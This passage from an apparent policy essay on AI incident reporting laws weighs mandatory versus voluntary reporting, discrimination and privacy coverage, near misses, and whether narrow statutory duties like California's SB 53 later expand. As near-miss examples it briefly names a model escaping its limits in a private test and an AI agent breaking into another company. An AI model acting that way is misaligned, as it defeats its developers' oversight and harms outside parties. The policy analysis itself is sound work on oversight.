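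Supporters of a short list can reply that existing agencies already deal with discrimination and privacy. An employment regulator knows what unlawful hiring looks like, which California's emergency office has no particular reason to know. The reply is fairly strong for privacy because every state already has a data-breach law. Those laws might not cover an AI agent that uploads a user's photographs to the wrong website, but legislators could extend them without creating a new system.

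The reply is weaker for discrimination. An agency may have ample power to punish the use of a biased hiring system but never learn of the bias, because it depends on complaints from people who can't see the pattern. The employer has the figures that would show it, but the developer of the underlying model usually doesn't, and may not even know that anyone is using the model to sort job applications. Adding discrimination to a law that binds only frontier developers would therefore achieve little. A reporting duty on employers, banks and welfare offices that use AI for important decisions would cover the organizations that have the relevant information.

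Even then, the trigger would be difficult to write. Discrimination usually shows up as a difference in rates, and a single rejection seldom proves it. A law could require a report when an employer's own checks find a large unexplained difference, but that might encourage employers to stop checking. Requiring regular checks, with results due on a fixed date, would work better, for the same reason that a fixed schedule suits tests of dangerous capabilities.

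A single office could still receive reports for existing agencies. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes many kinds of reports and passes each to the right body. It sends reports of oil spills to the environmental regulator and reports of train accidents to the railway regulator. An AI reporting office could likewise pass on a complaint about hiring, so the person making it would not have to work out which agency was responsible.

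Robusto proposes a voluntary hub that would accept reports of illegal discrimination alongside CBRN and cyber threats. This is an easy way to widen the scope, and victims, employees and researchers might submit useful reports. The companies responsible are unlikely to submit many, since few would volunteer evidence that they had broken the law.

### Combining a short duty with a wider voluntary scheme

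The usual compromise is to require reports of the most serious events and invite reports of everything else. Wei and Heim support something like this. The mandatory part gives the regulator a minimum it can enforce, while the voluntary part can collect near misses and reports from people outside the company.

The compromise works less well if only the company knows about a near miss. On a passenger flight, either pilot, the cabin crew or an air traffic controller might report a mistake. When a model escapes its limits in a private test, perhaps a dozen employees of one developer know, and the company may have good legal and commercial reasons not to report it. Under a voluntary scheme, the near miss is reported only if the company chooses to report it or an employee is willing to risk their job.

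Dixon and Frase found similar problems in health reporting, where voluntary schemes missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. They also note that the American government had relied on voluntary standards in cybersecurity but moved towards compulsory reporting in selected areas. These examples suggest that a voluntary scheme needs a common form and someone actively asking for reports, and that reporting important information may still have to be compulsory.

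AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum already have a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes this agreement as narrowly limited to national security and public safety, and says it is unclear how companies use it. The agreement would be a poor substitute for the voluntary half of a public scheme, which is meant to inform the government and to cover less dramatic failures too.

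A better division would make reporting compulsory for the near misses that are easiest to recognise. Theft of a model's weights and an agent's break-in at another company are obvious candidates, because a developer can identify either without deciding how close it came to a catastrophe. Reporting could stay voluntary for near misses that take more judgement to identify, such as a chatbot's bad advice that a doctor noticed in time. The duty would then cover somewhat more than deaths and disasters, but companies would not have to report every mistake their safeguards caught.

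### Do narrow duties widen later?

Supporters of a short list often hope that it will grow once people trust it. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) takes this view of reporting systems in general, arguing that governments can gradually build and expand them without huge budgets or new agencies. That is a sensible answer to the objection about cost, but it doesn't show that a legislature that has passed a narrow law will return to it.

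Blood transfusion is the closest of the medical examples. Wald and Shojania write that the Food and Drug Administration has required reports of major transfusion reactions since 1975, with a focus on preventable deaths and serious injuries. By 2001, regional and hospital schemes, including one for transfusions in New York State, were also collecting reports of near misses. This wider reporting took a long time to develop and came through new schemes alongside the federal requirement.

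Reporting systems have also expanded into new subjects. Wei and Heim note that they began with safety accidents and that organisations only later adapted them for security incidents. Cybersecurity reporting became more compulsory, and larger members joined the railway scheme. Supporters of a narrow AI law are counting on lawmakers to start with a list of deaths and later add near misses to the same duty, but none of these examples shows that happening.

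AI reporting mandates have so far spread to new jurisdictions faster than they have expanded to cover new kinds of events. In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the EU. By November they had added California and South Korea. New York and Illinois followed in the next year, largely copying California's list of events.

How easily a reporting duty can widen depends partly on who controls its scope. The American road-safety regulator issued an order in 2021 on crash reports for automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems, and had amended it twice by 2023. The order does not apply to general-purpose AI, but it shows that an agency can revise a reporting duty within a couple of years as it learns which reports it needs.

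The same flexibility lets an agency narrow a duty when its leaders change or the industry gains influence. A statute is harder to weaken or improve. California's legislators would have to pass another law to add an event to SB 53's list. The Moran bill would let the Secretary of Commerce add events by regulation but not remove the ones that Congress had listed.
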